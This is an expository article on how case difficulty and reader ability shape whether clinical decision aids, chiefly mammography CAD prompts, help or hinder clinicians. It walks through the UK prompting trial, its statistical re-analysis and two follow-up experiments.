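# Case difficulty and whether clinical decision support helps or harms

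## Decision aids, hard cases and how help and harm are counted

A clinical decision aid is software that gives a clinician a mark, a score, an alert or a suggested diagnosis but leaves the decision to them. Doctors have used such software for decades. Some programs warn about a prescription as the doctor writes it, others score X-rays, and since 1998 commercial systems have marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Newer aids include large language models that suggest a diagnosis from a written history or, in one recent case, from a recording of a hoarse patient's voice.

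Researchers usually judge a decision aid by how much more often, on average, clinicians are right with it than without it. That average can stay flat or even rise while the aid corrects clinicians on some patients and misleads them on others. Whether the aid corrects or misleads them has a good deal to do with case difficulty, meaning how likely clinicians are to get a case wrong without the aid. Much of the early evidence on this, and most of the vocabulary, comes from breast screening.

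### Reading a screening mammogram

A screening mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts of a woman who has no symptoms. The British health service's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* describes screening as a two-stage process. In the first stage a specialist studies the images and decides whether anything looks suspicious. Researchers call this person a reader, since radiographers and other trained staff do the job as well as radiologists. If something does look suspicious, the clinic calls the woman back for further tests, which is a recall. The second stage usually means more mammography and ultrasound, a physical examination and, if need be, a needle biopsy. (British documents also speak of "routine recall", which only means that the woman goes back on the list for her next regular invitation.)

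In Britain, the NHS guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, requires two readers to examine every woman's mammograms at the first stage, and a third can settle a disagreement. Many European countries also use double reading, while American clinics have more often relied on a single reader with a computer.

Some invented numbers illustrate the other terms. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 100 of them have breast cancer. Disease prevalence, the share of a group who have the disease, is 1%. A reader recalls 80 of the 100 women with cancer and 396 of the 9,900 without it. Her sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom she correctly flags, is 80%. Her specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom she correctly clears, is 96%. She has recalled 476 women, or 4.76%, which happens to match the rate that Diagnostic Imaging's *Double Reading with Arbitration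 Improves Cancer Detection from Mammograms* gives for the first reader across 805,206 British women. Only about one in six of the women she recalled has cancer.

The 20 women whose cancers she missed receive a normal result. Some of those cancers will be found at the next screening round, which in Britain is three years later. Others will cause symptoms sooner. A cancer diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal result is called an interval cancer. When experts re-examine the earlier mammogram, they can see the cancer in some cases but not in others.

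Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, tie these quantities together in one formula:

recall rate = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The last bracket measures how well the reader tells cancers from normal cases. It is 0 for someone who recalls both at the same rate and 1 for someone who never errs. For the reader above, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.76 = 0.0476. The first term makes up most of the total because cancer is so rare among the women screened. For every 10,000 women screened, a one-point drop in her specificity means 99 more healthy women are recalled, while a one-point drop in her sensitivity means one more cancer is missed. An aid that makes readers slightly too quick to recall therefore shows up in the clinic's figures almost at once, but an aid that makes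 them miss a few cancers may go unnoticed until the interval cancers are diagnosed. Because cancer is rare, laboratory studies also use test sets with a much higher share of cancers. At 1% prevalence, about two in 180 women would have cancer, but the 180 mammograms in the UK trial that Povyakalo and colleagues re-analysed included 60 cancers.

*Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes the usual procedure for reading mammograms with computer-aided detection (CAD). The reader first examines and interprets the mammogram as she would without the tool. She then switches on the tool, which shows a digitised copy of the image with marks, called prompts, on regions its algorithm picked out. She checks whether she overlooked anything in those regions and revises her decision if she sees reason to. The designers meant prompts to direct her attention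 and left her to judge what she finds.

Most of the prompts are false. Alberdi and colleagues cite a reported sensitivity of up to 90% for the market leader of the time, and an average of 2.06 prompts per case in one study. At that rate, the tool would produce about 20,600 prompts for the 10,000 women and 100 cancers in the example, and a reader would dismiss more than a hundred prompts for every one that marked a cancer.

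### The same reader, with and without the aid

To find out how an aid affects decisions, a researcher can have a reader judge the same case twice, once with the aid and once without. Each pair of answers falls into one of four cells.

| | Right with the aid | Wrong with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the aid | both right | hindered |
| Wrong without the aid | aided | both wrong |

An aided decision is one that the reader gets right with the aid and wrong without it; a hindered decision is the reverse. The terms come from Povyakalo and colleagues, and so does a short piece of arithmetic. The share of answers that are right with the aid equals "both right" plus "aided". The share that are right without it equals "both right" plus "hindered". Subtract the second from the first and "both right" drops out:

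net effect = share aided − share hindered

Two studies of quite different aids show real numbers in the cells. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis, had 26 British general practitioners choose prescriptions for 20 simulated patients each, before and after advice that she had set to be wrong 30% of the time. Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, tested the voice model mentioned above. Thirty-two throat specialists and trainees listened to recordings of patients and picked one of seven categories, such as a benign lesion or a possible cancer. One to two weeks later they went back over the same patients with their first answer and a card showing the AI's suggestion. (Hou and colleagues report the reversals and the accuracy rates; the "both right" and "both wrong"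 counts follow from these.)

| | Goddard: prescribing | Hou and colleagues: voice |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | 520 | 800 |
| Both right | 235 | 355 |
| Both wrong | 190 | 303 |
| Aided | 68 | 99 |
| Hindered | 27 | 43 |
| Right without the aid | 262 (50.4%) | 398 (49.8%) |
| Right with the aid | 303 (58.3%) | 454 (56.8%) |

The net gain is 68 − 27 = 41 prescriptions in the first study and 99 − 43 = 56 categories in the second, or about eight and seven percentage points. Reporting only the net gain would hide that the aid was associated with about two decisions that went wrong for every five it put right.

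A net effect of zero is even more awkward. The next example, again with invented numbers, has one reader and ten cancers. The second column gives the percentage of readers who miss each cancer without the aid.

| Cancer | Readers who miss it | Prompt on the cancer? | Without the aid | With the aid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | yes | recalls | recalls | both right |
| 2 | 0% | yes | recalls | recalls | both right |
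| 3 | 10% | yes | recalls | recalls | both right |
| 4 | 10% | yes | recalls | recalls | both right |
| 5 | 20% | yes | misses | recalls | aided |
| 6 | 30% | yes | misses | recalls | aided |
| 7 | 50% | no | recalls | misses | hindered |
| 8 | 60% | no | recalls | misses | hindered |
| 9 | 80% | no | misses | misses | both wrong |
| 10 | 90% | no | misses | misses | both wrong |

The reader recalls six of the ten cancers with or without the aid, so her sensitivity is 60% both times. With the aid, though, she goes from four to six on the six easier cancers and from two to none on the four harder ones. A colleague who ignored the prompts and gave the same ten answers twice could have the same two averages. Two averages of 60% over ten cases are consistent with anything from no reversals to eight, four in each direction. The result also depends on which cases are in the test set, since the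 aid would look excellent with only the six easier cancers and dangerous with only the four harder ones. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that something like this happened in the UK trial, where the average effect was not significant. In their view, gains and losses had cancelled out, and it would be a mistake to conclude that readers had ignored the prompts.

Reversals alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because readers are not perfectly consistent. Suppose a reader has a 70% chance of recalling a particular cancer each time she sees it, and reads it twice, independently and without an aid. The chance that she misses it first and recalls it second is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, and the chance of the opposite is also 21%. A researcher who called the second reading "aided" would count a great deal of help and harm from an aid that did not exist. These random changes should cancel out within any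 large enough group of cases, but a real effect will not if the researcher groups the cases sensibly. Povyakalo and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that a given reader recalls a given cancer with prompts, subtract the probability without them, and look at how the difference varies with the reader's ability and the difficulty of the cancer.

When Hou and colleagues split their cases by whether the AI was right, they found that accuracy rose by 14.7 points where the card was correct and fell by 8.7 where it was wrong. The overall gain of 7.0 points therefore implies that the card was right in about two-thirds of the assessments. If clinicians reacted to it in the same way, the card would help less in a clinic where it was right less often. Some of the gain may also not be due to the card. Every clinician saw the case first unaided and then with the card, and a second look can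 improve an answer by itself, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. Goddard tried to prevent this by not letting the doctors reread the case once the advice had appeared.

### Automation bias, and why hard cases are different

The usual explanation for hindered decisions is automation bias. *Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), defines it as the tendency to over-rely on automation. Psychologists developed the idea in aviation research. An older definition from that work, quoted in Goddard's thesis, describes automation used as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people take the machine's output as a shortcut and stop looking for themselves.

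People using a decision aid can make omission errors, missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, or commission errors, following a flag that is wrong. In mammography, Alberdi and colleagues describe an omission error as failing to recall a woman because CAD left her cancer unmarked, and a commission error as recalling a healthy woman because CAD marked something harmless. Omission errors lower sensitivity, and commission errors lower specificity.

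In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both in a simple flight simulator. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map for events that called for a button press. Half had a monitoring aid that announced the events. Skitka told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six more. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six silent events, against 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They still averaged more correct responses overall, 88.67 against 83.68. By the same subtraction as before, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and about six fewer on the other 12.

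Hindered decisions and automation bias only partly overlap. Some hindered decisions are due to ordinary inconsistency. A clinician who follows bad advice on a case she would have got wrong anyway has shown automation bias, but her case is counted as "both wrong" rather than as harm.

Difficulty matters because it affects how well a reader can check a decision aid against her own knowledge. Suppose she has overlooked a cancer that most of her colleagues would spot. A prompt draws her attention to the place, and she sees the lump and recalls the woman. If the prompt had marked normal tissue, she would have recognised that too and moved on. On a harder case, she may look straight at the spot and still not know whether to recall. She then has little to check the aid against, and the presence or absence of a prompt can determine whether she recalls the woman. Alberdi and colleagues think that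 readers do use prompts this way for what they call indeterminate cases. They quote a reader in an earlier observational study: "This is a case where without the prompt I'd probably let it go". Other readers in that study took the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall, although the device's labelling warned them against it.

Goddard's thesis gives this some support. Her doctors rated their confidence in each prescription on a six-point scale, and they were less confident on the scenarios that experts classed as hard. Among doctors who changed any answers, average confidence was 3.76 for the prescriptions they later changed and 4.5 for those they kept. The doctors were also poor at telling good advice from bad. Of the 95 changes between right and wrong answers, 28% were from right to wrong, close to the 30% of advice that was wrong. But Goddard found no significant difference between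 hard and medium scenarios in the number of hindered decisions, though with only 27 of these, the study was unlikely to detect a modest difference.

People who can check an aid's advice do not always do so. Skitka's students followed the wrong instruction more often than not despite having accurate gauges in front of them, though they were students in a laboratory with a joystick task competing for their attention. Expertise offers only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every reading came with a suggestion, so nobody can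 fill in the four cells and say how many of the errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

If a decision aid is usually right on the cases a clinician cannot resolve on her own, she does best to defer to it. Deferring does harm when the aid is wrong on those cases. How often that happens has to be measured, and it depends on the aid, the clinicians and how researchers decide which cases count as hard.

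## The UK trial of mammogram prompts and its re-analysis

The fullest early measurements come from a British trial of mammogram prompts. *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) describes two experiments testing whether a computer-aided detection (CAD) tool would be worth having in the national screening programme. The larger one ran from January 2001 to July 2002. Fifty readers at five screening centres (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians) each read the same 180 mammograms twice, once with prompts from a commercial tool, the R2 ImageChecker, and once without. The team trained all the readers on the tool and randomised the order of each reader's sessions.

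Of the 180 women, 120 had no cancer and 60 did. Screening had caught 40 of the cancers and missed the other 20, which were interval cancers that a panel of experts could see on the original films when they looked again. The researchers chose both easy and difficult cases, with several kinds of abnormality, so the women in the set may not be typical of those who come to a real clinic.

Alberdi and colleagues report that in both sessions the reader had the films on an ordinary viewer and a digitised copy printed on paper. The paper copy carried the tool's marks only in the prompted session. The reader then decided whether to recall the woman, as though nobody else would read her films.

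The prompts barely changed average sensitivity or specificity. The 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) for sensitivity was 0.76 to 0.80 both with and without prompts. For specificity, it was 0.81 to 0.86 without prompts and 0.81 to 0.87 with them. Radiologists and radiographers did about equally well. According to Povyakalo and colleagues, the team also compared more and less able readers and found no evidence that the tool affected them differently.

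The smaller experiment gave the tool a better chance of helping. Its 120 films included 44 cancers, all of which a film reader had previously missed, and the team favoured cancers that the tool marked. Among the 35 readers, sensitivity was 0.78 without prompts and 0.81 with them, and specificity was 0.86 without prompts and 0.87 with them. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 0.003 to a gain of 0.064, so a worthwhile improvement remained possible. Taylor and colleagues concluded that their results did not support using CAD in British screening, and their economic analysis found that prompts would add to the cost of screening. They suggested three reasons for the poor results: the tool marked too many harmless spots, it was weak on subtle cancers, and a prompt cannot help a reader decide what a suspicious spot is.

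### Aided and hindered decisions in the trial

The average could have stayed flat simply because readers ignored the prompts. A group of reliability engineers and psychologists at City University London obtained the raw data from Taylor's team and looked for other explanations. The engineers were used to safety systems in which two differently written programs do the same calculation, so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Earlier research had shown that the reliability of such systems depends heavily on how difficulty varies from one input to the next. The group treated the reader and the CAD tool as such a pair and analysed the trial case by case.

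Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, counted 2,994 unaided decisions about women with cancer. Readers missed the cancer in 741 of those decisions, and in 724 decisions made with prompts. Sensitivity calculated from these raw counts was 0.753 without prompts and 0.758 with them, slightly below the interval that Taylor and colleagues give.

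Readers missed a cancer 741 times without the prompts, and in 314 of those misses the tool had marked the cancer correctly. If readers had accepted all of those marks and changed nothing else, their sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points. It actually rose by about half a point, and readers with the prompts still missed a cancer 279 times when the tool had marked the right place.

Yet readers reversed their answers in about one in seven of the 2,988 cancer readings for which both answers survive, with 220 aided decisions and 202 hindered ones. If these reversals came only from readers' ordinary inconsistency, their direction should not depend on whether the tool was right about the case. Alberdi and colleagues therefore sorted the reversals by whether the tool was right. They counted it as right on a cancer if at least one prompt was on the cancer itself, and right on a normal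 case if it placed no prompts.

| Cases | Aided | Hindered | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers, tool right | 147 | 113 | +34 |
| Cancers, tool wrong | 73 | 89 | −16 |
| Normal cases, tool right | 103 | 42 | +61 |
| Normal cases, tool wrong | 443 | 495 | −52 |

Aided decisions outnumber hindered ones where the tool was right, and the reverse held where it was wrong. For the cancers, chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 3% of the time (p = 0.027). This p-value is somewhat too low, because the test treats all 422 reversals as independent when they come from only 60 cancers and 50 readers, and a single puzzling mammogram can supply a dozen or more. When the team counted each cancer as one observation, the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045).

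The normal cases are better evidence that prompts pushed readers in opposite directions. For them, the same test on the reversals gives odds of about one in ten million. On the 21 normal mammograms without a prompt, readers wrongly recalled 15.5% unaided and 9.7% with the tool, presumably because a printout with no prompts reassured them. On the 99 normal mammograms with a prompt, false recalls rose from 18.9% to 20.0%. That rise is not significant by itself, but there were nearly five times as many of these mammograms, so it offset most of the reduction on the others and specificity looked unchanged.

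The readers did not ignore the tool, but sorting cases by whether the tool was right does not directly measure their difficulty. To examine difficulty, the team drew a curve relating the effect of prompts to the share of unaided readers who had missed each cancer. Cancers missed by fewer than about 60% of these readers tended to become easier to detect with prompts, and those missed by more tended to become harder.

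### How the re-analysis measured difficulty, ability and impact

The 2013 re-analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues also accounted for the reader's ability. It describes each reading of a cancer with one number for that ability and one for the cancer's difficulty.

The difficulty of a cancer, d, is the share of readers who missed it without prompts. The average over the 60 cancers was 0.24, but about half had a d of 0.1 or less, including 18 that every reader recalled unaided (d = 0). Prompts could hardly improve detection of these easy cancers, and they did little harm either. In about 900 prompted readings of the 18, readers missed the cancer only four times, and each time the tool had marked it correctly.

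A reader's ability, s, is unaided sensitivity plus unaided specificity minus 1, which is the bracketed term in the recall-rate formula. Across the 50 readers, s ranged from 0.37 to 0.76 and averaged 0.57. Six readers had an s of at least 0.65.

Each reader judged each cancer only once with prompts and once without, so the data for any one pair consist of two yes-or-no answers. To estimate a probability from such answers, the researchers fitted logistic regressions, which in effect pool the answers of similar readers on similar cancers. A logistic regression works with the log-odds of a probability p:

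logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.2 when it is 0.9 and about −2.2 when it is 0.1. They can take any value, so a formula that predicts them never yields a probability below 0 or above 1. Povyakalo and colleagues transformed d and s in a similar way, with a small correction that keeps the result finite when d is 0. The transformed values are written d′ and s′ below.

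They fitted one model to the unprompted answers and another to the prompted ones. Both started from the same list of candidate terms: powers of d′ and s′ up to the third, and products of the two. A stepwise procedure began with a constant and then added the most informative term, or dropped one that no longer helped, until no change improved the Akaike information criterion. This criterion measures how closely a model fits the data and adds a penalty for every term, so that a model cannot win simply by being complicated. The procedure ended with

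logit(p without prompts) = a₀ + a₁d′ + a₃d′³ + a₅s′² + a₇d′s′

logit(p with prompts) = b₀ + b₁d′ + b₇d′s′ + b₉d′s′²

where p is the probability that the reader recalls the cancer and the a's and b's are numbers estimated from the data. Both formulas contain d′ multiplied by s′. Without such a term, a given rise in difficulty would lower the log-odds by the same amount for every reader. With it, how steeply a reader's chances fall as the cancers get harder depends on her ability.

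The impact of the tool is the difference between the two estimates:

impact(d, s) = p with prompts − p without prompts

A positive impact means that a reader of ability s is more likely to recall a cancer of difficulty d with the prompts than without them. As a check, the researchers modelled aided and hindered decisions directly, subtracted one from the other, and found the same pattern. A goodness-of-fit test gave no reason to reject either of the two original models.

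Across all 60 cancers, the largest estimated gain in the chance of recall is 0.087, from 0.66 to 0.75, for a reader with an s of 0.51 and a cancer that 28% of readers miss. The largest estimated loss is 0.225, from 0.74 to 0.51, for a reader with an s of 0.758 and a cancer that half of readers miss.

Povyakalo and colleagues plotted the impact for every combination of d and s, and found that a line at s = 0.65 roughly separated the readers who gained from those who lost. They therefore split the readers at that value and the cancers at d = 0.5, then went back to the raw answers to see how sensitivity had changed in each group.

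### Thirty-two readings gained and thirteen lost

With CAD, the 44 less able readers (s below 0.65) raised their sensitivity by 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028) on the 45 easier cancers (d below 0.5). The sensitivity of the six most able readers (s of 0.65 or more) dropped by 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257) on the 15 difficult cancers (d of 0.5 or more). The published abstract by Povyakalo and colleagues gives the same figures, though it calls all 50 readers radiologists. It concludes that CAD helped the less discriminating readers and hindered the more discriminating ones, but this leaves out the difficulty of the cancers.

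Multiplying each change by the number of unaided readings in its group turns the proportions into counts.

| Readers | Cancers | Recalled without prompts | Change with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 less able | 45 easier | 1,776 of 1,977 (89.8%) | +0.016, about 32 more |
| 44 less able | 15 difficult | 193 of 659 (29.3%) | no figure given |
| 6 most able | 45 easier | 248 of 269 (92.2%) | no figure given |
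| 6 most able | 15 difficult | 36 of 89 (40.4%) | −0.145, about 13 fewer |

The loss is nine times the gain as a proportion, but less than half the gain as a number of readings. On average, each of the 44 readers found less than one extra cancer among the 45 easier ones, while each of the six went from finding six of the 15 difficult cancers to just under four.

The counts also give a combined estimate for the two rows without a figure. Overall, the aided and hindered decisions on cancers add up to a net gain of 18. The 32 gained and 13 lost already give a net gain of 19, so the other two groups together must have had a net loss of about 1, although one could have gained while the other lost.

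For these groups, the figures only weakly support Povyakalo and colleagues' view that gains and losses had cancelled out. If the six readers had lost nothing, the net gain would have been about 31 recalls in 2,988 readings, or 1.0 percentage point instead of 0.6. In the smaller of Taylor's experiments, the interval for the change in sensitivity was almost seven points wide, so a study of that kind could hardly have distinguished a one-point gain from no gain.

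Their warning against applying the average to other clinics is better supported. If the two unreported changes were exactly zero, a trial with the same 60 cancers would have shown a gain of 1.2 points with only readers like the 44, and a loss of 3.6 points with only readers like the six. The 50 volunteers included few of the most able readers, and only a quarter of the cancers were difficult. There is no reason to expect either proportion to be the same in another country's screening service, or even at another British centre.

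All of these figures count a recall as correct if the woman had cancer, even if the reader recalled her because of a different feature. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, compared the positions of suspicious features that readers had marked on paper forms with an expert's record of where the cancers were. In about 13.5% of the recalls they examined, the reader had marked something other than the cancer. There were 196 such recalls with prompts and 196 without, so they do not explain the small net gain. But the 2013 figures do not separate them out, and a few could matter among 89 readings, though they would hardly matter among 1,977.

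The abstract of the 2008 paper could also mislead readers about the direction of the effect, because it describes only individual features that the tool had marked correctly. According to the abstract, a prompt on a cancer helped "especially for less accurate readers in more subtle cases", which sounds like the reverse of the 2013 result, a gain on easier cancers. The 2013 result covers whole cases, marked or not, and the tool failed to mark most of the difficult ones.

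### Six readers and regression to the mean

There are good reasons to doubt the loss among the six readers. Povyakalo and colleagues call their method exploratory and their dividing line "ad hoc", and they drew the line after seeing where the estimated impact changed sign. A confidence interval computed on the same data does not account for that choice. Setting the line at an s of at least 0.60 would have given a group of sixteen readers and probably a different loss. With only six readers, chance imbalances in the design matter too. Session order was random for each reader, which balances well over 50 people but could easily have left most of the six reading with prompts first.

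A more specific problem is regression to the mean. Anyone chosen for an unusually high score probably had some luck as well as skill, and the luck will not reliably return on the next attempt. A reader with a 30% chance of recalling each of the 15 difficult cancers would find 4.5 on average, but would find six or more about 28% of the time. Among 50 such readers, around 14 would reach six in a given session. If those 14 were tested again, their average score would fall, with or without computer prompts.

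The researchers chose the six readers roughly by ranking everyone on unaided ability and taking the best. They then compared those readers' prompted answers with the same unaided answers that had determined the ranking. Luck on the difficult cancers was only one influence on the ranking, since s also depends on the easier cancers and the normal cases. But each additional cancer recalled adds 0.017 to s, and four of the six were within 0.05 of the dividing line, so two or three lucky recalls could have put some of them over it.

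Unaided, the six recalled 40.4% of the difficult cancers and the other 44 recalled 29.3%. If that lead was entirely luck, the six should have dropped by 11.1 percentage points on a second reading, even without prompts. They dropped by 14.5 points, so luck would account for about ten of the 13 lost readings. This is the extreme case, because some of the lead was presumably skill. Still, Povyakalo and colleagues report that the difference between the two groups on the difficult cancers was not statistically significant, so it is hard to rule out that much of it was luck.

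Choosing the cancers by their unaided readings has the opposite effect. A cancer counts as difficult if at least half of the readers missed it without prompts, and some of those misses were bad luck. On a second reading, the difficult cancers should therefore look a little easier and the easier ones a little harder, even if the prompts have no effect. This works against both headline results, so it cannot have created either. It also cannot have offset much of the readers' luck, because a cancer's difficulty is based on 50 answers, while a single reader's score on the difficult cancers is based on only 15. In a typical case, chance moves a cancer's difficulty by about 0.07 at most, enough to push only borderline cancers across the cutoff.

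The evidence for a gain among the other 44 readers is stronger. Leaving out six possibly lucky readers makes the rest look slightly worse than they are, so their sensitivity should rise a little on a second reading. If the six readers' lead on the easier cancers was all luck, this effect would account for about 0.003 of the 0.016 gain, and the selection of cancers would bias the gain in the opposite direction. But the gain is small, and at the bottom of its confidence interval it amounts to about six readings in 1,977.

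Povyakalo and colleagues considered regression to the mean. They compared each reader's ability, s, with her unaided sensitivity, found no significant correlation (p = 0.08), and concluded that regression to the mean was unlikely to have influenced their results much. They reasoned that if the readers with the highest s did not have unusually high unaided sensitivity, luck had not inflated it, so it would not be expected to fall when measured again.

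This is not very convincing. With 50 readers, a p-value of 0.08 is weak grounds for assuming that there is no relationship, especially as sensitivity is one of the two components of s. The relevant comparison is on the difficult cancers, where the six were 11 points ahead. The group's own 2008 summary of the earlier analyses also fits the objection well. Alberdi and colleagues wrote that the tool seemed to reduce sensitivity mostly in the readers who were most sensitive without it, a pattern that regression to the mean would also produce.

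In that 2008 study, the group had avoided the problem by measuring difficulty and ability over all readings, both with and without prompts. A lucky session then raises a reader's score by the same amount whether or not she had prompts, so choosing the high scorers no longer favours the unaided session. But the study's regression covered only cancer features that the tool had marked, so it cannot show whether prompts make able readers do worse on cancers that the tool missed. The group went back to unaided scores for the 2013 paper.

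The most extreme estimates from the fitted models are another reason for caution. When Povyakalo and colleagues fitted the models only to cancers that the tool had marked correctly, the largest estimated loss was 0.428, from a 71% chance of recall to 28%. (The accepted manuscript gives 45 such cancers in two tables and 41 in a third. Alberdi and colleagues' 2005 count of 2,246 unaided decisions on these cancers is consistent with 45 cancers and 50 readers.) An able reader who relies too much on the tool should do worse when it leaves a cancer unmarked, but there is no obvious reason for her to do so much worse when it marks the right place. The estimate is for an s of 0.758, which only the best reader reached, so it may largely reflect one person reading unusually well in one session and normally in the next.

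The estimates for the least able reader contradict each other. Prompts seem to help her with easy interval cancers and harm her on hard ones, but this pattern reverses for cancers that screening had detected. All four effects are around 0.3 in size. Curves with squared and cubed terms often swing like this at the edge of the data, where there are few data points to constrain them.

The loss among able readers may still be real. If the six had fallen all the way back to the level of the others, they would have ended up at 0.293, but they ended up at about 0.259. The remaining gap is only about three readings, but the selection of cancers should have pushed the figure up. Good readers also plausibly have more to lose. Someone who correctly identifies 40% of the difficult cancers may abandon some of those suspicions after seeing an empty printout, while someone who never noticed the cancers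 has no suspicions to abandon. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues cite an experiment with spelling and grammar software in which unflagged errors did more damage to skilled writers than to unskilled ones. Newer software may have a similar effect on mammogram readers. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract from the British Society of Breast Radiology, links cancers that an AI failed to prompt with lower reader performance.

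A third reading would have done much to settle the question. If each reader had seen the cases twice without prompts, the first session could have identified the able readers and the difficult cancers, and the second could have served as the comparison for the prompted session. A test that needs no new readings would use the existing data and rank the readers only by how well they cleared the 120 normal cases. Luck on the cancers would then not affect which readers ranked best, although the ranking would also favour readers who are reluctant to recall anyone.

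Neither approach would make up for how few cancers the tool got wrong. The trial contained only 15, and on some of these the tool had placed prompts elsewhere on the film. Alberdi and colleagues judged 15 too few to estimate reliably how a missed cancer affects the reader, and ran two follow-up experiments with a set of mammograms in which the tool had missed 20 of the 30 cancers.

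## Cancers the computer did not mark: two follow-up experiments

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes the two follow-up experiments. The team had planned only one, in which all the readers saw the prompts, to estimate how often readers make mistakes when the tool's output is wrong. The readers did so badly that the team ran a second experiment, without prompts, to find out why.

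### Twenty readers with prompts, nineteen without

Study 1 used 60 cases, half of them cancers, from a collection that the tool's manufacturer had used to train its algorithm. The tool had marked ten of the 30 cancers correctly, placed prompts only in the wrong places on 11, and placed no prompts on the other nine. Twenty readers from three screening centres (12 radiologists, seven radiographers and a breast clinician) read the set once, with prompts. All had taken part in the trial.

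The team did not warn the readers that the tool would do much worse than before, since a warning might have changed how they used it. They also tried to disguise the change. Each of the three sets in the trial had 60 cases and 11 to 13 correctly marked cancers, and the new set was close to this. Ten readers completed a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought that the tool had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five found its prompts more useful than in the trial, because fewer of them were distracting. There were indeed fewer: the tool had left 18 of the 30 normal cases unmarked, against six to 11 in each of the trial's sets. (The team gives the tool's specificity on the new set as 27%, which does not fit these counts.)

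On average, the readers recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the prompted sessions of the trial. Individual readers ranged from 27% to 70%. For the unmarked cancers, the average was 21%. Seven of these nine cancers were each missed by at least 18 of the 20 readers, and two were missed by all 20.

The blank printouts might have misled the readers, or the cancers might have been very hard to see. Study 2 gave the same 60 cases, without prompts, to 19 readers who had not seen them before. They recalled 68% of all the cancers and 46% of those the computer had not marked.

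| Share of women recalled | Study 1, with prompts | Study 2, without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |
| 10 cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 unmarked cancers | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases with prompts | 8% | 13% |
| 18 normal cases without prompts | 6% | 12% |

The differences were statistically significant for cancers overall, the two groups of cancers the tool had missed, and the normal cases without prompts.

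### Six cancers that were probably invisible

Readers in everyday practice find about 80% of cancers, so even the unaided readers struggled with this set. To learn how hard the cancers were, the team asked six of the 19 readers in Study 2, whom the heads of their centres considered among the most senior or experienced, to look at the 30 cancers again. This time they knew where each cancer was and whether it was a mass or a calcification (tiny deposits of calcium). They rated the technical quality of the films, the density of the breast tissue, and how hard each cancer was to detect and to assess. They also estimated how many readers would recall each woman, on a scale from "all/most" to "very few/none".

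The judges' estimates closely matched the number of readers who had recalled each cancer in Study 2 (correlation rho = 0.843, where 1 would be a perfect match). Some of this agreement was built into the design, because the judges had supplied six of the 19 sets of recall decisions and could look at their own answers while estimating.

For seven cancers, at least half the judges expected almost no one to recall the woman. At least two judges described one of the seven as visible but difficult. The team concluded that the other six were probably occult, meaning not visible on a mammogram. Five of the six were calcifications, and most judges rated the films of five as poor.

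If a cancer does not show on the film, a reader who recalls the woman must be reacting to something else, and a reader who clears her has made no mistake, so neither decision is much evidence of how prompts affect detection. But some of the six may have been at least partly visible. The judges' list of seven included both cancers that nobody had recalled in Study 1, yet six unaided readers had recalled one of them and four had recalled the other. Based on how often these readers recalled normal cases, two or three recalls for each would have been typical.

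With the six cancers reclassified as normal, overall sensitivity was 61% in Study 1 and 73% in Study 2. It was 33% and 54% for the unmarked cancers, and 55% and 67% for those marked in the wrong place. All three differences between the studies were still statistically significant. But four of the six reclassified cancers had been unmarked, so the comparison for unmarked cancers is now based on five mammograms. In Study 1, 16 of the 20 readers recalled the same one of these five, which accounts for about half of that study's recalls for unmarked cancers.

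### Differences between the two groups of readers

The team could not randomise readers between the studies because they designed Study 2 only after seeing Study 1's results. They considered the two groups equivalent in experience and qualifications, although 12 of the 20 readers in Study 1 were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 in Study 2. This difference alone should matter little, since radiologists and radiographers had done about equally well in the trial.

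A bigger worry is that the readers in Study 1 recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including for the ten cancers that the tool had marked correctly, where the prompts should have helped. In the trial, readers had missed slightly fewer such cancers with prompts than without. Readers who were simply more reluctant to recall anyone would produce the same pattern.

A general reluctance to recall should lower the log-odds of recall by a similar amount on easy and hard cases, which allows a rough estimate of its effect. The log-odds were lower in Study 1 than in Study 2 by about 0.75 for the correctly marked cancers and by 0.5 to 0.75 for the cancers marked in the wrong place and the normal cases. A reluctance of that size would by itself lower the recall rate on the five remaining unmarked cancers from 54% to between 36% and 42%. The actual rate was 33%, so the blank printouts may account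 for only a few points of the 21-point gap.

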